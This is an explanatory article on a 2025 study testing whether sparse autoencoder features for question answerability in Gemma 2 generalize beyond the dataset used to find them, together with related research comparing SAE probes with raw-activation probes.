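# Do Sparse Autoencoder Features Generalize? The 2025 Answerability Study by Heindrich, Torr, Barez and Thost

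## Sparse autoencoders, probes and the origin of the study

Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study what happens inside neural networks. An SAE splits a language model's internal activity into many separate "features". Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person would recognize, such as French text or an error in code. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this hope on one concept, answerability, meaning whether the given text or the model's own knowledge is enough to answer a question. They searched Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions in one dataset, then tried the same features on other kinds of questions. Classifiers trained directly on the model's activity did better than the features on the original dataset. On the other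 questions, single features ranged from close to chance to better than the classifiers, whose own results were inconsistent.

### From the residual stream to features

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe the residual stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the channel through which the layers communicate.

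The individual numbers in the vector usually mean little. A model seems to represent many more properties of a text than the vector has dimensions, so the properties have to be stored as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. An SAE is a small second network meant to undo this overlap. It takes in one residual-stream vector x and is trained to rebuild it from a few active units out of a very large set.

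The encoder first computes a number for every feature, the pre-activation:

a = Wx + b

Each row of W is the direction along which one feature reads the residual stream, and b holds an offset for each feature. Next, a function with the name JumpReLU sets small values to zero. Every feature i has its own threshold θᵢ, which the SAE learns in training:

fᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ is above θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

These are the post-activations, and nearly all of them are zero for any given token. The decoder then adds up the output directions of the features that remain, each in proportion to its value:

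x̂ = Df + c

Here the columns of D are the output directions and c is another offset. Training pushes down the sum of two penalties:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in f)

The first penalty grows as the copy x̂ moves further from the original. The second adds a fixed amount λ for each active feature. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU to SAEs, points out that these two aims conflict. For a given training method and number of features, greater sparsity typically makes the copy less accurate. JumpReLU's threshold reduces this conflict a little. A feature's pre-activation is often slightly positive even when the property it represents is absent. The older ReLU function cuts off at zero, so it keeps these false positives. Lowering b removes them but also shrinks the genuine activations. A separate threshold can remove them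 without changing the strength of the activations above it.

This loss does not refer to concepts. Training keeps a feature because it helps reconstruct x with few active features, so researchers have to check separately whether it also represents something recognizable.

### Probes and unfamiliar data

One way to check is with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's internal activity. A residual-stream probe, or raw probe, gives each number in x a weight and adds up the results:

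score = v · x + c

If the score exceeds some threshold, the probe assigns the example to one class, say "answerable", and otherwise to the other. Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes that may use at most k neurons. With k = 1 the probe shows whether a single neuron carries the property. Heindrich and colleagues carried the idea over to SAE features. Their 1-sparse SAE probe takes one feature and fits only a slope s and an intercept t:

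score = s × aᵢ + t

Since aᵢ is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in x, this is a raw probe whose direction the SAE fixed in advance. A raw probe could always copy it, so on the data used for training a well-fitted raw probe should do at least as well. Heindrich and colleagues accordingly treat the raw probe as an upper bound for in-domain data, meaning test examples from the same source as the training examples. (Reading the feature after the JumpReLU step changes little in principle: any cut-off on the post-activation corresponds to a cut-off on the pre-activation.)

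A raw probe is therefore almost certain to do better in-domain, so the case for SAE features has to rest on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ in kind from the training data. A raw probe has thousands of weights, and some of them will fit chance patterns in the training set. The SAE learned each feature's direction without the labels, so there is some reason to expect a feature to generalize better. But this reason is limited, because picking the best performer from the 131,000 features in each SAE that Heindrich and colleagues used is also a way of fitting the training set.

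OOD tests also help show what a feature represents. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for "is a politician", which may have found a feature for anything political if the negatives (the examples without the property) are other people's names, or a feature for people if the negatives are random words. Either probe would score well on its own data. The problem is worse for answerability, because a question can lack an answer for very different reasons: the passage omits a date, an equation contains a variable with no value, or the person in the question is made up. A feature for answerability itself should respond in all these cases. A feature that responds to a mismatch of topic between passage and question will do well on a dataset whose negatives are mismatched pairs, but probably not on others. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests like these because, as Kantamneni, Engels and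 colleagues (2025) observe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with.

### The state of the evidence in 2024

Few people were running such tests in 2024, and the mood around sparse autoencoders was hopeful. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In May 2024, Anthropic reported features for sycophancy, bias and insecure code in Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model.

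Researchers still judged SAEs mostly by how well they copied the language model's vectors. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, including the ones used in the answerability study. Their primary measure was the rise in the language model's prediction error when the SAE's copy replaces the original vector. By default, they tested the SAEs on text from the same distribution as the training text. They also tried other collections and found the worst results on Europarl, a multilingual dataset, but they were still measuring the quality of the copy rather than how well the SAEs captured any concept. They wrote that there was "no consensus" on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

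Heindrich and colleagues judged that the concepts researchers had studied were either easy, like sentiment or the language of a text, or close to syntax, like subject-verb agreement. A forum post from that period, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, raised the possibility that SAEs recover the structure of the dataset rather than that of the model. *SAEBench* (2025) later offered a broader test that combined eight metrics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) advised against using two of them.

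The closest forerunner of the answerability study is an October 2024 Anthropic note by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. ("Dictionary learning" is the wider family of methods that includes SAEs.) The researchers compared SAE features with raw activations for detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons, and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shown at a lab meeting. One classifier used the middle layer's residual stream directly. The other used all the SAE features together, with a penalty that shrinks the weights and drives many to zero. Using an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, they trained both classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and on one they label "human".

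Classifiers using features and those using raw activations performed similarly on most of these tests. Features matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic prompts, provided the classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On the human set, reading only the last token worked better, and Heindrich and colleagues later did the same. Raw activations were slightly ahead on that set in Sonnet.

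Bricken and colleagues translated one synthetic set of prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On the translated prompts, the feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw classifier 0.90, a larger difference than on the untranslated ones. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the classification threshold, so a probe can lose accuracy on new data simply because all its scores have shifted.

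This was a real but limited success on unfamiliar data. The 0.96 result used an SAE trained on a mix with 90 percent biology data, which a general-purpose SAE does not get. Translation also changes the form of a prompt but not what makes it harmful. Heindrich and colleagues call the task "mostly lexical", and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *SAE Probing*, remarked that the note tested variations of one dataset in a single setting.

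Bricken and colleagues also found a misleading cue in their own data. One feature that counted strongly toward a "harmless" classification responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. It was active in 10 to 15 percent of the examples in three synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones. When they appended similar formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, both classifiers rated almost all 900 as harmless. The features revealed this flaw, which would have been hard to find in raw activations. But because several of the datasets shared the same accidental cue, a good score on a second synthetic dataset was weaker evidence of generalization than it appeared.

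The other warning concerned format. Bricken and colleagues got good results only when the texts used to train the language model, the SAE and the classifier either all marked the speakers with "Human" and "Assistant" tags or all left the tags out. Heindrich and colleagues cite this as a sign that SAE probes are brittle, but Bricken and colleagues found that consistent tags mattered for the raw classifier too. Lieberum and colleagues had addressed the problem for the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 by training its SAEs on ordinary documents wrapped in Gemma's chat markers.

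### A project about circuits

The answerability study began as a different project. In 2024 Heindrich applied for $11,000 through Manifund, a funding platform where individual "regrantors" give out money from their own budgets. Of this, $8,000 was for three months' salary during a research visit to the Torr Vision Group in Oxford, and $3,000 was for computing or conference fees. Philip Torr and Fazl Barez would mentor Heindrich, and Veronika Thost of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab would collaborate.

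The plan was to explain SAE features through circuits, the chains of earlier features that cause a given feature to activate. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Heindrich argued in the application that this can produce explanations that are too broad or illusory, and that tracing causes might correct them. Heindrich also warned that the circuits might be too distributed, that they might run through features nobody can interpret, or that the SAEs might not be good enough.

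The money came from Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and is a co-author of *Gemma Scope*; Manifund lists the full $11,000 among Nanda's grants. Nanda had suggested that Heindrich apply, and disclosed having mentored Heindrich in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. In a public comment on the application, Nanda called SAEs one of the most promising areas in the field and hoped to see features whose meaning is ambiguous from the texts that activate them but clear from the circuit. Nanda had more doubts about the project than about Heindrich. Nanda saw "a good chance this project doesn't really go anywhere interesting", because the question was hard and open-ended and it would be easy to switch between directions without doing any of them properly. Nanda still thought the application was "a pretty obvious accept" because the sum was small and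 there was some chance of an interesting result.

Heindrich explained the change of plan in the final report to Manifund. Heindrich collected datasets in four areas (cybersecurity, sycophancy, bias and answerability), identified relevant features in Gemma 2, and traced their causes with attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how much each component contributes to a result. In all four areas the circuits were highly distributed, which was the first risk listed in the application. The features also behaved inconsistently across examples from the same area. Explaining what causes a "sycophancy feature" is of little use if it fires on some sycophantic examples and not on others, so Heindrich turned to whether the features represent general concepts at all. The report covers this stage in a few sentences without figures, so it explains the change of plan well but is weak evidence about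 circuits.

The study used answerability, one of the four areas, as its test case. The published reason is that answerability often depends on background knowledge specific to a domain, such as mathematics or facts about people, and so looks different from one domain to the next. The work took the summer of 2024 and five more months part-time. All $11,000 went to salary, and the Oxford group paid for computing and travel.

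The preprint came out in February 2025. A month later, Nanda's team reported its own negative results with SAE probes in a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. A workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models at ICML 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper, and a revised version followed in September.

The February abstract stated that SAE features transfer inconsistently and that raw probes "similarly show high variance out of distribution". The ICML abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* says more specifically that the features' performance ranges "from almost random to outperforming residual stream probes", but it omits the remark about raw probes. Heindrich and colleagues kept the new wording in September. Neither version states that SAE features generalize worse than raw probes.

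## The answerability experiment and its results

Heindrich and colleagues searched for answerability features in one dataset, SQuAD, and tested them on four others. All five datasets pair an English question with some context, but they differ in why some questions can't be answered.

| Dataset | Examples | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2,000 for training, 1,800 for testing | Passage on England's first known beer pump. "When was John Lofting born?" | Passage on mergers of German secondary schools starting in 2010/2011. The question asks when the schools last merged. |
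| IDK | 484 | "Singapore has reported 16 deaths." "Where are the deaths?" | "Showed the arrest of the prime suspect." "Where was the arrest?" |
| BoolQ_3L | 2,000 for training, 2,000 for testing | Passage on the renewal of *Grey's Anatomy* for a fifteenth season. "Is season 14 the last of Grey's Anatomy?" | Passage on Discover credit cards. "Are pasilla chiles and poblano chiles the same?" |
| Equation | 2,000 | n = 53, v = 90. n / v = | n = 17, u = 38. n × t = |
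| Celebrity | 600 | Short text praising the actor Gerard Butler. "Do you know what their age is?" | The same text and question about "Tania Scott" |

The first three datasets already existed, and Heindrich and colleagues built the last two for the study. For Celebrity, they listed the 1,000 most popular actors since 1990, measured by the number of ratings their films had received, and invented unknown people by combining common North American first and last names. This dataset is probably the furthest from SQuAD, where a question is answerable if the passage contains the answer. Celebrity passages never contain the answer, so answerability depends on what the model learned in training. The labels are based on fame, though, and Heindrich and colleagues do not report checking whether the model could correctly give each actor's age.

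Heindrich and colleagues used the instruction-tuned (chat) version of a model they call simply "Gemma 2". It must be the 9-billion-parameter model, because that is the only instruction-tuned one for which Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs. It has 42 layers, and SAEs were available for layers 9, 20 and 31. Heindrich and colleagues used layers 20 and 31, about halfway and three-quarters of the way through, because they assumed that a high-level concept like answerability appears in the middle and later layers. At each layer they used the larger of the two available SAE sizes, with about 131,000 features.

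### How the search worked

Each SQuAD prompt consisted of an instruction to answer the question, then the passage, then the question. Heindrich and colleagues recorded every feature's value at the last token, when the model has processed the whole prompt. They then fitted a 1-sparse probe for each feature on 2,000 SQuAD examples, half of them answerable.

They ranked the features with 5-fold cross-validation: they divided the examples into five parts, fitted the probe on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test. For the best features, they then fitted a final slope and intercept and applied these unchanged to the other datasets. Labels from those datasets therefore had no influence on the ranking.

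The raw probe used the same kind of training data. Heindrich and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among 26 strengths of regularization, a penalty on large weights that makes it harder for a probe to fit chance patterns. They also repeated the training with ten random samples to see how much the outcome depended on which examples the probe got.

Heindrich et al. also tested whether several features together would do better than one. They couldn't try every combination, since 131,000 features form more than 8 billion pairs, so they built the groups up step by step. At each step they tried adding each of the 500 best single features to each of the 50 best groups so far, stopping when the groups had five features. This takes at most 25,000 trials per step, but it can miss features that are weak individually and strong together.

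### What a fixed direction allows

The main results use pre-activations, for which a little algebra shows why a 1-sparse probe is a raw probe with a fixed direction. If wᵢ is the direction along which feature i reads the residual stream x, and bᵢ is its offset, then

score = s × aᵢ + t = s × (wᵢ · x + bᵢ) + t = (s wᵢ) · x + (s bᵢ + t)

Fitting the slope s can only stretch, shrink or reverse the direction wᵢ. A probe on k pre-activations is also a raw probe, and its direction combines k of the SAE's 131,000 directions.

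This is why the raw probe is an upper bound in-domain, apart from sampling noise and the effects of regularization. The reasoning does not apply to test data of a different kind. Training picks the direction that best separates SQuAD's answerable and unanswerable questions, and another direction may do better on Celebrity. If a feature beats the raw probe there, a better direction existed and training on the SQuAD labels did not find it.

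The fixed list also limits how much a single-feature probe can gain by luck. On 2,000 balanced examples, a feature unrelated to answerability would be right about 50 percent of the time, give or take a percentage point, and the luckiest of 131,000 such features would reach roughly 55 percent. A score of 80 percent is far too high for this kind of luck, but it could still come from a cue specific to SQuAD.

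### Results on familiar and unfamiliar data

As expected, the raw probes did better than the best features at layer 31 on SQuAD itself, with an accuracy of about 0.9 compared with about 0.8.

Heindrich and colleagues present most of the transfer results as plots, without exact figures. At layer 31 the four unfamiliar datasets gave four different pictures:

- On Equation, several features and the raw probe all did well.
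- On IDK, the dataset most like SQuAD, a few of the top features matched the raw probe.
- On Celebrity, a few features did well and the raw probe did badly.
- On BoolQ, the features did badly. In the revised version of the paper, the caption to the opening figure calls performance there almost random.

Results were generally worse at layer 20. The good results on Equation dropped considerably there, which counts against the idea that answerability is easier to detect in mathematics. Features and raw probes both did worst on Celebrity, although one feature did better than chance. Heindrich and colleagues suspected that the model has special features for knowledge about celebrities, and that a search on SQuAD does not rank these highly.

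The raw probe was also an unstable baseline, because its accuracy on unfamiliar data varied strongly across the ten training samples. Heindrich and colleagues concluded that its ability to generalize depends heavily on minor differences in the training data. The SAE had fixed the features' directions in advance, but which features were chosen still depended on the dataset used for the search.

When Heindrich and colleagues trained on 2,000 BoolQ examples instead and tested on the other datasets, results could become considerably worse for everything. They also varied too much to show whether a feature's in-domain rank was related to how well it transferred. The researchers suggested that the BoolQ data might be of lower quality. Its unanswerable examples combine a passage from one example with a question from another, so they cover only one way of being unanswerable.

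Heindrich and colleagues reworded the SQuAD prompt in five ways, for instance by replacing "passage" and "question" with "excerpt" and "inquiry", and this made little difference to either the features or the raw probe. The failures elsewhere are therefore unlikely to have occurred because the features or the probe depend on the exact wording of the instruction. However, the passages and questions still came from SQuAD, so this was a much milder test than a new dataset.

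Heindrich et al. repeated the analysis with post-activations. They found fewer relevant features, because many were inactive at the last token. Some of the features they found still generalized well, so the overall result does not depend on using pre-activations.

### Groups of features and their directions

Because the datasets differ so much, Heindrich and colleagues expected that combining features might make a better general probe. Larger groups improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did no better overall than the best single feature, and sometimes did worse. We would expect this if the extra features mostly help with SQuAD's peculiarities. Probes built on larger groups also have more freedom to fit the training set, so they lose part of the advantage expected from a fixed direction.

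To compare directions, Heindrich and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Raw probes from different training samples were very similar to one another. Features were only slightly similar to the raw probes, and even less similar to other features. The best feature was the closest to the raw probes, though still not close. (In a space with thousands of dimensions two random directions are almost at right angles, so even a low similarity can be well above chance.)

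Quite different directions can therefore separate SQuAD's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones reasonably well. The training data alone are not enough to determine which direction, if any, represents answerability in general.

The raw probes all point in nearly the same direction, which is harder to reconcile with how much their accuracy differs on new data. Small differences in direction may matter more on unfamiliar data. Alternatively, the probes may order the examples in much the same way but place the cut-off between the classes differently. The study reports only accuracy, which cannot separate these explanations. AUROC would have helped because it measures the ordering without depending on a cut-off.

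Larger groups of features came closer to the raw probes. Heindrich and colleagues took this as "some weak evidence" that raw probes learn specialized directions that could be built from more general SAE features. The evidence is weak because each added feature gives a group's probe more flexibility to fit the same SQuAD labels as the raw probe, so the two would probably converge whether or not the individual features were general.

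### Good features that the search misses

Heindrich and colleagues also searched for features separately in each dataset, using that dataset's own labels. Every time, they found a single feature with an accuracy of over 80 percent. Luck is not a plausible explanation here either, because even with the 484 examples of IDK, the best of 131,000 unrelated features would get only about 60 percent right. At layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, Equation and Celebrity were different from the ones the SQuAD search had found.

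The study's central finding is that the SAE contains features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions in each dataset, but a search on SQuAD often fails to find them. Heindrich and colleagues write that the standard procedure "can easily fail, even if good features are available". They attribute this to the way SAEs are trained and to feature splitting, in which a broad concept is divided among several narrower features.

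A feature that does well on one dataset may not represent answerability, though. One that separates Gerard Butler from Tania Scott may respond to famous names, and one that works on Equation may respond to undefined variables. The per-dataset search shows that each kind of unanswerable question has some feature that detects it, but the results would look much the same if the SAE had no general answerability feature.

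In the final report on the grant, Heindrich wrote that no feature "reliably generalized" to all the unfamiliar datasets better than the raw probe. Some features beat the probe on particular pairs of training and test datasets, while others were close to random. This test is strict, because a feature has to beat the probe on every dataset to pass. The raw probe didn't beat every feature on every dataset either, since some features did better on Celebrity.

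The ten resampled raw probes were unstable, so they don't provide a fixed standard for judging SAE features. They also contradict the common summary that SAE features generalize worse than raw probes. The later abstract by Heindrich and colleagues does not mention this instability, so someone who reads only that abstract could easily assume the standard is fixed.

### How far the evidence reaches

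Someone with labels only for SQuAD could not have told which of the top features would work on unfamiliar data such as Celebrity. Comparing the best of several features with a typical raw probe therefore favors the features, because the best of ten raw probes might also look good. Ranking features by their SQuAD performance was still somewhat useful. At layer 31, the three best features on SQuAD also happened to generalize better than the others, though in other settings this held only for the best one.

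All the main results also come from a single model. Heindrich and colleagues tried unofficial SAEs for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model and found no feature that was accurate enough even in-domain. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B and in the base models, which have no chat training, the best features reached only about 70 percent accuracy. Because in-domain accuracy was so limited, these attempts do not show whether the same pattern of transfer holds in other models. The Llama result might be due to poor SAEs as much as to the model.

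Heindrich and colleagues acknowledge that features depend heavily on how an SAE was trained and on what data, but they would still expect certain features to be present if SAEs are to be useful in practice. They also concede that their techniques for training SAE probes were "rather simple" and did not give the best possible results, but they say their aim was to show that existing methods are not good enough at finding features that generalize.

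The reply holds for the narrow claim that ranking features on one labeled dataset, an ordinary way to look for a concept, can mislead. It does not support a broader claim about existing methods, because Heindrich and colleagues tested only a few of them. They report no test of one obvious alternative, which is to search for features in four of the datasets at once and test them on the fifth. A feature chosen because it works on passages, equations and celebrities together would be less likely to depend on a quirk of any one dataset.

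Heindrich and colleagues name another limitation, that few good SAEs for instruction-tuned models were publicly available. Lieberum and colleagues had already tested a partial workaround in 2024, applying SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the activations of the chat version. Replacing the original vectors with these SAEs' copies raised the model's prediction error only slightly more than using SAEs made for the chat version, although the base-model SAEs did less well on a direct measure of copying error. They covered all 42 layers at the same width of 131,000. Testing them could have shown whether layers 20 and 31 were good places to look, though an SAE can copy activations accurately without capturing answerability.

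The shortage has since eased. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 at five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE has a counterpart for the instruction-tuned model, and at four layers per model the residual-stream SAEs have up to about a million features. McDougall and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned versions on data closer to real use, with real user prompts and Gemma's own responses instead of documents wrapped in chat markers.

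Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, used features from one of these SAEs, for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, to choose small sets of training examples for other models, which is a different problem from answerability. Repeating the answerability study on Gemma 3 could cover many more layers and model sizes, though still only one developer's models. It could also test how much the result depends on the particular SAE, because McDougall and colleagues trained some of these SAEs more than once from different random starting points.

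## Other tests of sparse autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data

Two other groups tested SAE probes on unfamiliar data at about the same time as Heindrich and colleagues. Both worked with Gemma 2 9B, mainly at layer 20. Each used either many more features and datasets than the answerability study or a much simpler concept than answerability. In both cases, probes on raw activations usually did better than SAE probes.

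### A hopeful post and a negative paper

The first results were encouraging. For their 2024 post *SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels collected more than 60 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They compared a probe on 100 SAE features with the best of five ordinary methods. The SAE probe had the higher AUROC in 27 percent of all combinations of dataset and training-set size, and in 35 percent of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When they flipped 30 percent of the training labels, it beat a raw probe on about 40 percent of the datasets. They attributed this to the small set of meaningful features, which leaves a probe less room to fit wrong labels.

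They found no such advantage on unfamiliar data. The difference was within the margin of error on most of the eight datasets, and the SAE probes performed much worse on translated text.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets and a stricter comparison. For each dataset, they selected whichever of several methods did best on held-out training data, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final test scores. When labels were wrong or test data was unfamiliar, the held-out data would predict test scores poorly, so in those cases they compared one SAE probe directly with a raw probe.

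| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | The researcher picks SAE probes on 14 of 113 datasets, and the average score falls slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
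| Unfamiliar data | 8 datasets, 300 altered test examples each | SAE probe often worse than the raw probe |

Of the eight unfamiliar test sets, three were translations, three changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests.

In one translation task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 in French. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English and completely inactive on the French, so it tracked the English wording better than the concept. Kantamneni and Engels had already attributed a similar failure to the mostly English text used to train the SAEs, so the translation tasks partly measure which languages an SAE was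 trained on.

The paper also offers an explanation for the small advantage in the 2024 Anthropic note. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, as the note had, SAE probes beat last-token raw probes on 19.6 percent of datasets, compared with 2.2 percent when both used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7 percent when they added a raw probe that learns which tokens to attend to. More than half of the SAE probes' apparent wins had come from comparing them, with access to the whole prompt, to raw probes that used only the last token.

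### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on detecting harmful user requests, a task where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They made the task harder by including jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying, and harmless requests about harmful text, such as counting its words. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples with four kinds of jailbreak. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other collections and used two new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as listing synonyms.

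The raw probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Single features from the original Gemma Scope SAEs did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Smith and colleagues then trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. After this training, the best single feature came close to the raw probe in some cases.

Probes with several features did almost perfectly on familiar data, but their performance dropped more than the raw probe's on the new examples. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

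The researchers also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's copy x̂ instead of the original vector x. Its score was 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data (0.039 with the SAEs trained further on chat). The copy therefore seems to lack information that matters mainly on unfamiliar data. This problem comes from the SAE itself, not from how they picked features.

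Heindrich and colleagues used the same chat model and layer, but their raw probes were erratic on unfamiliar data. Harmful requests may have more in common across datasets than unanswerable questions do. Smith and colleagues had also cleaned their training data. Using SAE features, they had found, for instance, that only the harmless examples contained questions, and removing such cues helped the raw probe too.

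In the discussion of the report, Sam Marks objected that these experiments did not really test SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not do better, because a classifier that uses only a few sensible concepts does not necessarily generalize better. Marks said a fair test would let a person look at the features and discard those that seem irrelevant to the task, which a raw probe does not allow. Neel Nanda replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

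Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to Marks's test on three datasets, using OpenAI's o1 model instead of a person. They gave o1 descriptions of eight features, told it how the test data would differ, and had it rank the features by relevance. On two datasets, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data. In the "living room" task, o1 correctly ranked the "living room" feature first, but discarding the others cannot make that feature recognize French. Marks's point is still a good one for answerability, because Heindrich and colleagues ranked features by accuracy alone, and a person might have noticed that a feature responds to something peculiar to SQuAD.

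### Evidence in favor of SAE probes

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a much more positive conclusion with the same family of SAEs. They used all of an SAE's features instead of a few. For each text, they added up each feature's values over all tokens, set the sum to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ones and zeros. They compared this with a raw probe on the last token and with a classifier that uses only word counts.

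On tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic text, the SAE classifiers often did better than both. They scored above 0.8 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed cases and false alarms. The approach also gave promising early results on images, even though the SAEs were trained only on text.

Their main test of transfer was toxicity detection in five languages. Classifiers trained on English scored 15 to 20 percent lower on other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. The detailed comparison with raw probes is closer than the general conclusion suggests. At layer 20, the SAE classifier scored 0.784 to the raw probe's 0.770 in the chat model, and 0.794 to 0.792 in the base model. At layer 9, the raw probe was slightly ahead in both models. Using only the 10 to 50 features that differed most between toxic and harmless text gave a better average score than using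 all of them, although the full set gave the best individual results.

In another experiment, closer to answerability, Gallifant and colleagues predicted whether the 9B chat model would answer a factual question correctly. With the original passage, the SAE classifiers scored above 0.8 and generally beat raw probes. When they removed the passage or swapped in a misleading one, scores fell by about 20 percent. Features from the much smaller 2B model worked almost as well as the 9B model's own.

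The SAE classifier in this comparison uses every token while the raw probe uses only one, the same weakness that Kantamneni and colleagues found in their own tests. Gallifant and colleagues also left to future work any tests of shifts between domains, such as from news to social media. Their results are good evidence that a large set of features can make a useful classifier, but they provide little evidence about whether a single feature captures a general concept.

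*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clearer success on unfamiliar data. Goodfire trained probes on artificial messages to find personal data, such as names and addresses, in real messages to Rakuten's AI agents. SAE probes lost much less accuracy on the real messages than raw probes did, including raw probes that learn which tokens to attend to. However, a small language model trained for the task matched or beat the SAE probes, and Goodfire had a commercial interest in the result because it was building a product for a client. Labeling individual tokens, often in Japanese, is also quite different from judging a whole question.

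### How a feature can have gaps

Several properties of the SAEs themselves could explain the negative results. Heindrich and colleagues mention one, feature splitting, but do not test for it directly.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting with an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found two features for words starting with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Either feature alone misses many cases, but a probe that uses both does well. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless if the training data contain both lowercase and uppercase words, but if the data contain only lowercase words, a search will find only the lowercase feature.

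They also discovered a worse problem, which they call absorption. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction h, at right angles and both of length 1. The vectors for two words might then be:

sun: x = s

short: x = s + h

The natural solution is one feature that outputs s and another that outputs h. "Short" then needs both features, so the copy is perfect but the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the second feature outputs s + h instead, it can rebuild "short" alone, and the penalty is only λ. Training therefore favors this second solution. The "starts with S" feature now has to stay silent on "short", which it can do by reading along s − h:

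sun: (s − h) · s = 1

short: (s − h) · (s + h) = 0

The feature seems to detect words starting with S, but it does not activate on "short". Its pre-activation on that word is also zero, so using pre-activations, as Heindrich and colleagues did, would not avoid the problem.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B. One feature detected words starting with S fairly well but missed "short", and a feature for "short" carried the missing information. When they removed the "starts with S" part of the "short" feature, that feature no longer significantly affected the model's spelling of the word. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. No SAE feature did as well as the raw probes on this task.

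Something similar could happen with answerability. A general feature for unanswerable questions might not activate on unknown people and undefined variables because narrower features have absorbed those cases. This would explain why Celebrity and Equation have their own best features, but so would Gemma having no general concept of answerability. The larger groups of features do not show which explanation is right either, because there is no reason a search on SQuAD would add a feature for unknown celebrities.

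### Features that follow surface cues

A feature can also score well because it responds to something that merely accompanies the concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seem to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between texts containing step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text.

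Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of the words that each feature responded to most strongly into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became noticeably more active, though for some the effect was small. For features that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. Ma and colleagues judged none of the 248 features tested this way to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down".

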